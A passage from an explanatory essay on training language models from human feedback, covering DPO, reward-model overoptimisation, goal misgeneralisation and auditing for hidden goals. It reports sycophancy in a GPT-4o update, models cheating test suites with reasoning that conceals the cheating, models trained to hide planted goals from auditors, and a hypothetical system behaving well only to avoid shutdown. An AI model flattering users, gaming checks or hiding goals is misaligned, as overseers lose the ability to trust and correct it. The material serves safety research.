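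g = λ log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − λ log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)),

and the loss is

−log P(y₁ over y₂) = log(1 + exp(−g)).

This is the loss that developers use to fit a reward model, with the policy's probabilities in place of the reward model's scores. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer adjusts the policy to minimise this loss on the recorded comparisons. The developer therefore doesn't have to train a separate reward model, use reinforcement learning or generate new answers during training.

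At the start, π equals π₀, so g is 0, the predicted chance that raters prefer y₁ is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. That chance rises to 73% when g reaches 1. With λ = 0.1, this requires the policy to raise the probability of y₁ relative to y₂ by a factor of about 22,000. If the whole change falls on one answer of 200 tokens, it averages about 5% per token.

Each DPO training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the policy's implied reward ranks the pair wrongly. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO did at least as well as ordinary RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

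They also prove that DPO can represent any reward that the Bradley–Terry model can learn from comparisons, up to a constant for each prompt. Unlike in the grid worlds of Knox and colleagues, the missing constant is harmless here, because each run is a single answer and the constant changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

Like the method it simplifies, DPO assumes that raters are noisily rational and share one hidden reward, so if they share a fondness for long answers, the policy learns it too. Ideally, the compared answers also come from the reference policy. Developers who reuse public comparisons of another model's answers can reduce the mismatch by first training the reference policy to copy the preferred answers.

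The penalty constrains the policy less in DPO than the first formula suggests. If raters always choose y₁, the loss keeps falling as y₂ becomes less likely, whatever the value of λ. A developer who trains for long enough on a small set of one-sided comparisons can therefore move the policy far from the reference policy.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Overoptimisation means training so hard on a learned reward that its score rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality with human raters would have taken far too many comparisons, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models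 with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n involves no training, and its KL divergence follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in gold score under best-of-n closely followed the curve

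gain = d(α − βd).

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly further optimisation reduces that improvement. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 and n is about 1,400. It returns to zero at d = 5.

| Answers per prompt, n | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
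| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

In this example, 100 samples already give 94% of the largest possible gain, so stopping early costs little. Nobody will draw 200 billion answers per prompt, so best-of-n is unlikely to undo all of its own benefit here. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, because each step builds on the one before. Its curve was

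gain = d(α − β log d),

with its own values of α and β. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a KL of 6 can be a lot for one method and very little for the other.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, and the curve then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random noise in the proxy explains only part of the pattern. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise that varies just as much. Half of any rise in the score is then a real gain in quality, so quality still goes up. For quality to fall, the relation between score and quality has to change as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They had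 seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

Larger proxies and more data reduced the damage. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This result comes from only two policy sizes.

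These experiments used GPT-3 models, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a reward model actively. The gold model's preferences also counted as true by definition, so the results don't account for any faults in human labels. Later work by Rafailov and others, cited by Aouad and colleagues, found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, even though they drop the reward model.

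### What ten times more data adds

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their model, the average gain in true quality can be no larger than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

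The formula comes from a selection problem. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of N random answers is about σ√(2 log N) above average. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. A KL divergence of K lets the policy choose from roughly e^K answers. The smaller of these two numbers determines the gain.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, and 1% of answers are relevant to any one prompt. Then log(1 + 2pM) is about 7.6, and the gain can't exceed 3.9σ. Using more KL than 7.6 does not raise this ceiling and increases the risk of overoptimisation. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by 14%, to about 4.5σ. Doubling the 3.9σ ceiling would take about 800 trillion comparisons.

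To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They used each proxy to choose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score its choices reached before overoptimisation set in. Reweighting the answers with the formula for the best policy gave similar results.

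With error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest gain. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the error-free ones, it explained about 95% to 96%. Growth in proportion to M or to the square root of M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the experiments are stronger evidence that the gain grows slowly than that it follows the square root of log M exactly.

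These experiments used no human labels and trained no policy with reinforcement learning. The theory also assumes that quality is normally distributed, which wasn't quite true of the prompts that Aouad and colleagues checked. Still, buying more of the same comparisons will probably do little to improve a disappointing policy.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

If more labels add little, a developer might look for a more accurate judge instead. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) tested whether the judge that is most accurate on a fixed set of comparisons also trains the best policy. The judges were language models, which are now often used in place of a scoring network. Some gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first.

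The task was creative writing. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It then labelled more pairs to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Throughout training, each policy wrote new pairs of stories, a judge picked the better story in each pair, and DPO updated the policy.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on the fixed test more often than the judges that answered immediately, at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak score from the gold judge. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. Greater accuracy didn't always help within one type of judge either. A partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better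 policy than a later version with 82.3%.

Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60. In one experiment, a policy rose to 803 under a trained reasoning judge and then fell to 501. By then, a policy judged by the same model without judge training had reached 542.

The ranking of the two types of judge is less convincing than the general warning about accuracy. The gold judge gave immediate verdicts and came from the same family of models, so it may have favoured the same stories as the judges that worked this way. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained by immediate verdicts in only 42. The two types of judge were also trained differently, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning.

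High ratings from the gold judge did not guarantee good writing either. In one setting with immediate verdicts, 94% of the stories opened with the same line when the policy was at its peak. The judge could not detect this repetition because it compared only one pair of stories at a time, though a human reader would notice it after a few stories.

### How low average error can hide a bad policy

Accuracy on a fixed test is an average over its examples, so a rare error hardly affects it. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) analysed how this affects training in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low average error but the policy trained on it has high regret.

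Suppose one action in one situation makes up a millionth of the training data, and the reward model gives it the highest possible score when it deserves the lowest. This mistake adds only a millionth of the reward range to the average error. A policy trained on the reward may still choose that action whenever it can.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a small enough error rules this out if the data cover every action in every situation. Let ε be the average error as a share of the reward range, and let L be the most regret the developer will accept, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. D(s, a) is how often action a in situation s occurs in the data. Regret stays below L if

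ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range J / range R) · min D(s, a) · L.

Here range J is the difference in return between the best and worst policies, and range R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward for a single step. The discount factor γ ensures that (1 − γ) · range J / range R is at most 1. Taking this most favourable value, a rarest case of one in a million and an acceptable regret of 10%, the average error has to be below

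0.000001 × 0.1 / √2 ≈ 0.00000007.

An average error of 1% would be about 140,000 times too large. A better proof wouldn't help much, because the bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

Language models often produce answers that have a probability of less than one in a million. If a model gives every token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion.

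A developer usually can't make the error as small as the theorem requires and has to accept a given error ε. The training data are then unsafe if the situations and actions of some bad policy make up less than ε of them. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Its training data may contain many harmful answers in ordinary English but hardly any with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model can then give harmful answers in that style very high scores with little effect on its average error.

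Adding examples of the emoji style moves the problem to another style. If the accepted error is 1% and 100 bad policies have no situations and actions in common, at least one of them must account for 1% of the data or less, so no way of choosing the data is safe.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty doesn't remove the danger. The formula for the best policy shows why. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores all the other answers equally. Under the best policy, the harmful answer has more than half of the probability once its score exceeds the others' by more than λ log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8λ. With λ = 0.1, an error of 1.4 points is enough.

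These results describe the worst case, because the definition counts data as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits them well enough, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that it is unclear how much of the trouble seen in practice comes from this mismatch. He calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes uses.

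That seems about right, though the worst case may be more likely than it sounds. Optimisation selects for high scores, including mistaken ones, so it is more likely to find an error than random sampling is. Tien and colleagues' simulated feeding robot, which moved its spoon behind the person's head, is an example of the mismatch arising without anyone deliberately constructing it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

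OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

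For example, suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0 on signals that favour agreement, and a flattering answer scores the reverse. The main signal starts with 75% of the total weight, and each of three changes reduces that by 10 percentage points. The frank answer still has the higher weighted score after the first change (0.65 to 0.35) and the second (0.55 to 0.45). After the third, the flattering answer scores higher (0.55 to 0.45), although none of the changes would have reversed the result by itself.

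OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem for different reasons:

| Test | Result | Why it wasn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluations | Generally good | None of those required for release measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | It relied on ratings, preferences and usage |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other two results |

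The user trial was a particularly poor check on the new reward, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The experts' impressions were the only evidence against the release, and OpenAI later called its decision to go ahead "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to OpenAI. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it was revising its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block a release over behavioural problems even when the user trials looked good, to give hands-on testing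 more influence, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before its release.

GPT-4o's sycophancy was a different failure from the one in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Their proxy was a poor copy of the gold model, so a more accurate copy would have helped. But a reward model that perfectly predicted when users press the thumbs-up button would have made GPT-4o at least as sycophantic.

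### Comparing the safeguards

Early stopping has the most direct evidence. Quality peaked and then fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, and often in those of Raychev and colleagues, so stopping at the peak would have avoided the loss. But a developer can't find the peak from the learned reward alone, because its score keeps rising after quality starts to fall.

People can look for the peak by comparing answers from earlier and later versions of the policy. If the later version is 130 Elo points worse, people who share the gold judge's standards should prefer the earlier one about 68% of the time. Around 60 comparisons would usually be enough to detect that drop, and around 270 would be enough for a drop of 60 points. Both numbers are small next to the tens of thousands of comparisons used to train a reward model. But the people have to be better judges than the learned reward, and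 the users in OpenAI's trial were not.

A KL penalty mostly acts as automatic early stopping. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but left the gold score unchanged. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A strong penalty can also limit real improvement. In the creative-writing experiments, the weakest of five penalties gave the best policy, with a peak rating of 1,122 compared with 357 for the strongest. Longer training might have changed the order.

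A limit on average divergence also allows large changes on rare prompts. Suppose a policy matches the reference policy on 999 out of 1,000 prompts, but on the last one always gives an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times. The divergence on that prompt is 13.8, but the average over all prompts is only 0.014.

Using a group of reward models targets such cases more directly, because several models are less likely to make the same rare mistake. Suppose three models score an odd answer 5, 0 and 0 and an ordinary good one 1, 1 and 1. The odd answer has the higher average, but the ordinary one wins if the developer ranks answers by their lowest score. Aouad et al. cite studies by Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. that reduced overoptimisation by combining models in robust ways. According to the title of the Eisenstein study, groups "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward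 hacking, as one would expect if the models sometimes share an error.

Fresh labels during training address the cause of the problem by training the reward model on the answers the policy now gives. Without them, the Pong player never learned to score. For language models, Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If α = 1 and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning, the gain with one reward model peaks at about 1.4 and falls back to zero at d = 7.4. If the developer covers the same distance in four equal stages, each with a new reward model, the formula gives a gain of about 5.1.

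That figure is a calculation and is probably optimistic, because it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the law to break down when the stages become short. The creative-writing experiments don't settle whether the figure is right, because they used new pairs of stories but kept the same judge, and some policies still got much worse after their peak. New judgements also have to come from people who can tell a good answer from a pleasing one. The thumbs-up data in the GPT-4o update came from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI thinks the data probably amplified the model's sycophancy.

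## Testing what the trained system pursues

A policy can score well on a reward with no known faults and still go wrong in a new setting, because several goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Four things can differ on the way from people's wishes to a policy's behaviour. A table-wiping robot could show all of them at once:

| | Table-wiping robot | Why it can differ from the line above |
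|---|---|---|
| What people want | A clean table that isn't sticky | – |
| What their labels reward | A table that looks clean in photographs | Raters can't see stickiness |
| What the reward model scores | A bright table top | Clean tables happened to be brighter in the labelled photographs |
| What the policy has come to pursue | Rubbing the middle of the table | Every stain in training was in the middle |

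Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a similar list of three objectives: the one the designers have in mind, the one they build the system with, and the one that best describes what the system does. When the reward is learned from people, the second objective splits into the labels and the reward model, since the model can depart from the labels. In their sense, a policy pursues a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing that task well, whether or not the network contains a desire or any representation of the goal.

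Labels can fail to match what people want even when raters see everything. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. A rater who thinks rinsing the sponge leads to cleaner tables may reward a robot for rinsing, and the robot may then rinse far more than the table requires.

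Reward models add errors of their own. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose and refine guesses about what a reward model wrongly scores highly. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with redundant spacing or made-up content, and raters are unlikely to have wanted the extra spaces.

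### Several goals, one training record

When two versions of a network do equally well in training, which one the developer gets depends on the network's design, the training algorithm and the random starting values. Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

One of their examples comes from a simulated 3D world, where an agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and loses reward for a wrong visit. The agent doesn't know the order at first, but in training a partner bot often visits the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always takes a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too and kept losing points, even though it received its past reward as an input. It would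 have scored higher by standing still. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of skill, and lost far fewer points.

This can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten example dialogues about sums containing exactly two unknowns, written as letters. In each example, the computer asks for the value of both letters and then gives the answer. Gopher also handled sums with one or three unknowns. But given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to answer once it had the value of every variable.

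A third example shows that partial identifiability isn't the whole explanation. In a small grid world, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. It can also collect shields, which destroy monsters but earn no points. One agent trained only on runs of 25 steps, when monsters are nearly always around. In runs of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. It had earned points for apples and never for shields, so its training data was enough to tell the two goals apart, but it still learned a partly wrong goal. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on runs of 200.

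### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. This reward is correct for a developer who wants the agent to collect coins.

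For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

A success rate alone could have hidden this by looking like a partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent running through a level often picks up the coin in passing. The 3.63-point difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

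Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of them greatly improved the result, and more variation helped further. A maze experiment was less encouraging. A simulated mouse that had always found its cheese in the top right corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese around within a region near that corner during training, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large. Perhaps a few levels that break a pattern completely help more than many that depart from it only slightly.

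Either way, someone has to know which pattern to break. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. Its developers would be unlikely to have thought of including a pandemic in the training data.

Finding out what a policy has learned instead also takes some work. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to reach the end wall, and ordinary levels don't distinguish the two. So Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, which suggests it had learned to move right.

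The agent's critic, the value function that guided its training, had learned something different. Across 950 images, its estimates of future reward were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through, so someone who inspected the critic to learn where the agent was going would have wrongly concluded that it was heading for the wall.

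Sometimes a test has no wrong answer. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Neither choice was wrong, because its developers had never had to decide whether colour or shape mattered.

These experiments show that the failure can happen but provide little evidence about how often it does, because researchers designed most of the settings to produce it, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge about their own. The CoinRun agent also had no concept of a coin before training, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about coins.

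### A possible case from human feedback

Clear examples involving human feedback are harder to find. Shah and colleagues offer InstructGPT as a possible example. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Shah and colleagues suspect that harmful questions were rare in training, so "give an informative answer" fitted the data about as well as "give an informative answer if it does no harm".

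Another possible explanation is that the raters preferred such answers because OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first, in which case the policy did what the labels rewarded. One of the InstructGPT researchers guessed instead that the raters had disagreed with each other, which would have made the reward noisy. A developer would respond to each explanation differently, with more varied prompts, better instructions or more raters per prompt, but the advice on shoplifting doesn't show which explanation is right.

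### Auditing a model with a planted goal

Anthropic avoided this uncertainty by building a model whose goal it knew. In 2025, it trained the model to exploit systematic errors in RLHF reward models and to hide that it was doing so. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* reports that four human teams then investigated the model. The model pursues high scores from reward models even when those scores are mistaken, so its behavior departs from what people want but looks successful to anyone who checks only the reward.

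Anthropic later released a version that outsiders can study. It is based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and its training began with synthetic documents describing 52 reward-model biases. The model withstands "black box red-teaming", meaning attempts to expose the hidden goal using only the model's inputs and outputs. This suggests that behavioural tests can miss a hidden goal, but the evidence is limited because the developers set out to make the model hard to catch.

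In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much different tools help an auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Many readily admitted to their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method had them imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised admissions.

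The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of test conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
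| Many varied openings that the model had to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second language model wrote the varied inputs. When the auditor had to write them itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

The averages combine behaviours with very different detection rates. Ordinary chat exposed a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but deference to users in only 17. The summaries from the other agent raised detection of deference to 41 runs but lowered detection of the animal welfare concern to 37. Flattery shows up in ordinary answers, so an auditor can find it without a confession. A behaviour that appears only on a particular subject or in a long conversation is much easier to miss.

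A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose half of all models have one and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If a run finds the behaviour 35.5% of the time, a model that passes still has a 39% chance of having one. With the best tool in the table, the chance is 30%. Even these figures are generous to the audit, because every model in the experiment had a hidden behaviour and the auditor knew it.

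Averaged over five tools that read or alter a model's internal activity, success rose only from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models that had learned from conversations, the success rate hardly changed. The advantage of the best conversational tools also shrank on those models, and it largely disappeared when they had the stronger training against confessing. This matters because policies trained on human data mostly learn from examples and rewards rather than from documents that describe their faults.

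A better auditor might do more with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools turned up useful evidence that the agent failed to use, because it rarely called the tool, couldn't pick out the relevant part or didn't draw the right conclusion.

### When learned cheating spreads

In late 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models because they had no access to Anthropic's models or training tasks. They describe the attempt in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

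Researchers trained Olmo and GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on hard programming problems. Most of the reward came from passing automatic tests, and the researchers had left three loopholes open. One let a program redefine equality so that any answer matched the correct one. In one version, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, the model learned about the loopholes from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents, and the prompt didn't mention them.

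All four models learned to cheat in the first version under most training settings. In the second version, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

Misconduct did spread beyond cheating, but unevenly. The most misaligned model from the second version misbehaved in 65% of trials on a test called Frame Colleague. It averaged 12.8% over six tests, and would have averaged about 2.4% without Frame Colleague. Two of the four models also became more misaligned from the documents alone, before they had any chance to cheat. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompt, all the models learned to cheat, yet the largest became less misaligned. So the replication supports Anthropic's finding that learning to cheat can lead to other misconduct, but it doesn't show that this happens reliably.

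Models trained with a KL penalty, which developers use against overoptimisation, still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning unexpectedly described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. A developer who relied on reading that reasoning could have missed the cheating. These models also showed less misconduct elsewhere than models trained without the penalty, so the developer might have thought the penalty had worked.

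These models cheated a test suite and no rater was involved, so they are evidence about human feedback only by analogy. The same is true of CoinRun and the spheres, where the rewards came from the games. The shoplifting advice came from a policy trained on human comparisons, but its cause is uncertain, and Anthropic deliberately planted the goal in the audited model. There is little direct evidence that ordinary human feedback leads a policy to competently pursue the wrong goal when the labels and reward model are both correct. Such evidence would be hard to get because a researcher would first have to show that both were correct.

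### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Many people have taken the good sense of language models as a sign that this problem is easier than it once seemed. Matthew Barnett made a careful version of this argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long argued that human values are too complex to write down. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, someone asks a genie to get their mother further from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it.

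Barnett distinguishes specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from making an AI system care about maximising that function. He thinks GPT-4 went a long way towards the first task, since anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer. This takes more than understanding human values, because a system that understood them might still lie about them or keep silent. He argues that MIRI's researchers used to present both tasks as hard, and that the first has turned out easier. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that those researchers expected AI never to understand them.

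In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He argued that getting something into a system's predictions is a different problem from getting it into the system's preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes the second problem harder because there is more to get across. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

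The participants seem to agree, despite their tone, that GPT-4 can describe human values and that this doesn't make a system act on them. They disagree about whether the description helps. One participant suggested that it does, because a developer can now point to human values with a very short instruction, "ask the language model what is good". Another objected that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is just as short and solves nothing. A third replied that the stranger doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model built into the system would. A more technical worry was that when a system knows more about the world, every goal becomes easier to point to, including the wrong ones, so what matters is how easy the right goal is to point to compared with the others.

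*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a later essay, supports Barnett's view with the point that models trained on human text have to learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean very early. The CoinRun agent was not trained on human text and lacked this advantage.

Barnett's narrower claim holds up fairly well, since developers already use AI judges in place of many human labels. But he also describes the function as safe to optimise, and the evidence is against that. The policies that Raychev and colleagues trained against language-model judges often peaked and then got worse. A judge that is right about the outcomes people ask about can still be wrong about the ones that optimisation finds.

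The models that Golechha and colleagues trained are better evidence for Yudkowsky's distinction. They learned to use the loopholes even though their prompt prohibited it. This doesn't show that understanding is useless, because training rewarded cheating. A fairer test would give a capable language model a correct reward that fits two goals, and see whether understanding what the developer meant makes it more likely to pursue the right one. Gopher failed something like this test with "What's 6?", but it is an old model and had seen only ten examples.

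Vojta Kovarik, another participant, granted that current models care about people's preferences but doubted that they care robustly, meaning without other goals alongside, in unfamiliar situations, and under much stronger optimisation. This seems the most useful way to put the disagreement, because a developer can test how far good behaviour extends, while nobody in the discussion could say what observation would distinguish a model that has human preferences from one that only predicts them.

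### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Alex Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), argued against a different assumption, that a system trained on reward will end up wanting reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes the algorithm behind the CoinRun agent. In the simplest of them, each training step changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π(a | s).

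Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, R is the reward that followed and η is a small step size. If R is 10, the action becomes more likely, and if R is 0, nothing changes. Reward determines which behaviour training strengthens, but the policy doesn't have to represent reward or aim at it.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. If the task is to eat a pizza, for example, the agent would give up the pizza to get the reward.

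Turner's argument fits the CoinRun agent well, since it ran past the only object that gave reward. It also fits the agent with the spheres, which could observe its reward falling and carried on. Both agents are small, however. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's argument clearly wouldn't cover a system that plans by choosing the action it predicts will bring the most reward. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have already learned what reward is when reinforcement learning begins.

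The cheating on programming tasks doesn't show whether the models' goal was to make the tests pass or to get reward, because passing the tests earned the reward and both goals led to the same actions. To tell them apart, someone would have to offer a model a choice between passing the tests and being rewarded. Even if Turner is right, his conclusion is only mildly reassuring, since a model can cheat, and misbehave elsewhere, without having reward as its goal.

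### What a pass would show

Training a new agent can expose a bad reward model, but it reveals nothing about the policy a developer already has, so the developer has to test that policy directly. If the policy behaves well in all 100 new settings picked at random from some collection, its failure rate across that collection is probably below 3%, but it could still fail every time in a kind of setting the collection doesn't include.

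Shah and colleagues describe the hardest case, a system that pursues an unintended goal but behaves well because it expects its developers to shut it down otherwise. Such a system would pass any behavioural test it recognised as a test. This case is hypothetical, but it is a good reason to examine internal representations too, even though doing so has produced modest results so far.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
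|---|---|---|
| Change something that never varied in training, such as the coin's position, and compare with a baseline that ignores the goal | Success doesn't depend on that feature or on luck | All the features that nobody thought of changing |
| Make two cues conflict, such as colour and shape | Which of the two the behaviour follows | Whether it really follows a third cue that happens to agree with the right one |
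| Leave a loophole open and forbid its use | The policy didn't take this loophole in this setting | Loopholes that are harder to notice or that pay better |
| Audit the model through conversation, with many varied prompts | This auditor found no hidden behaviour | Behaviours that need a rare trigger, or that training has taught the model to conceal |
| Read the model's written reasoning | The model didn't state a plan to cheat | Whether the reasoning describes how it reached its answer |
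| Examine internal representations | The tools found no trace of the goals they can detect | Goals the tools can't detect, and whether what they do find, as with CoinRun's critic, is what drives the behaviour |

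## Adding written rules to learned preferences

Goals learned from people's judgements have always depended partly on written instructions, because raters work from them. Lambert describes these instructions as intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities, that the developer and the company supplying the raters agree on before work starts.

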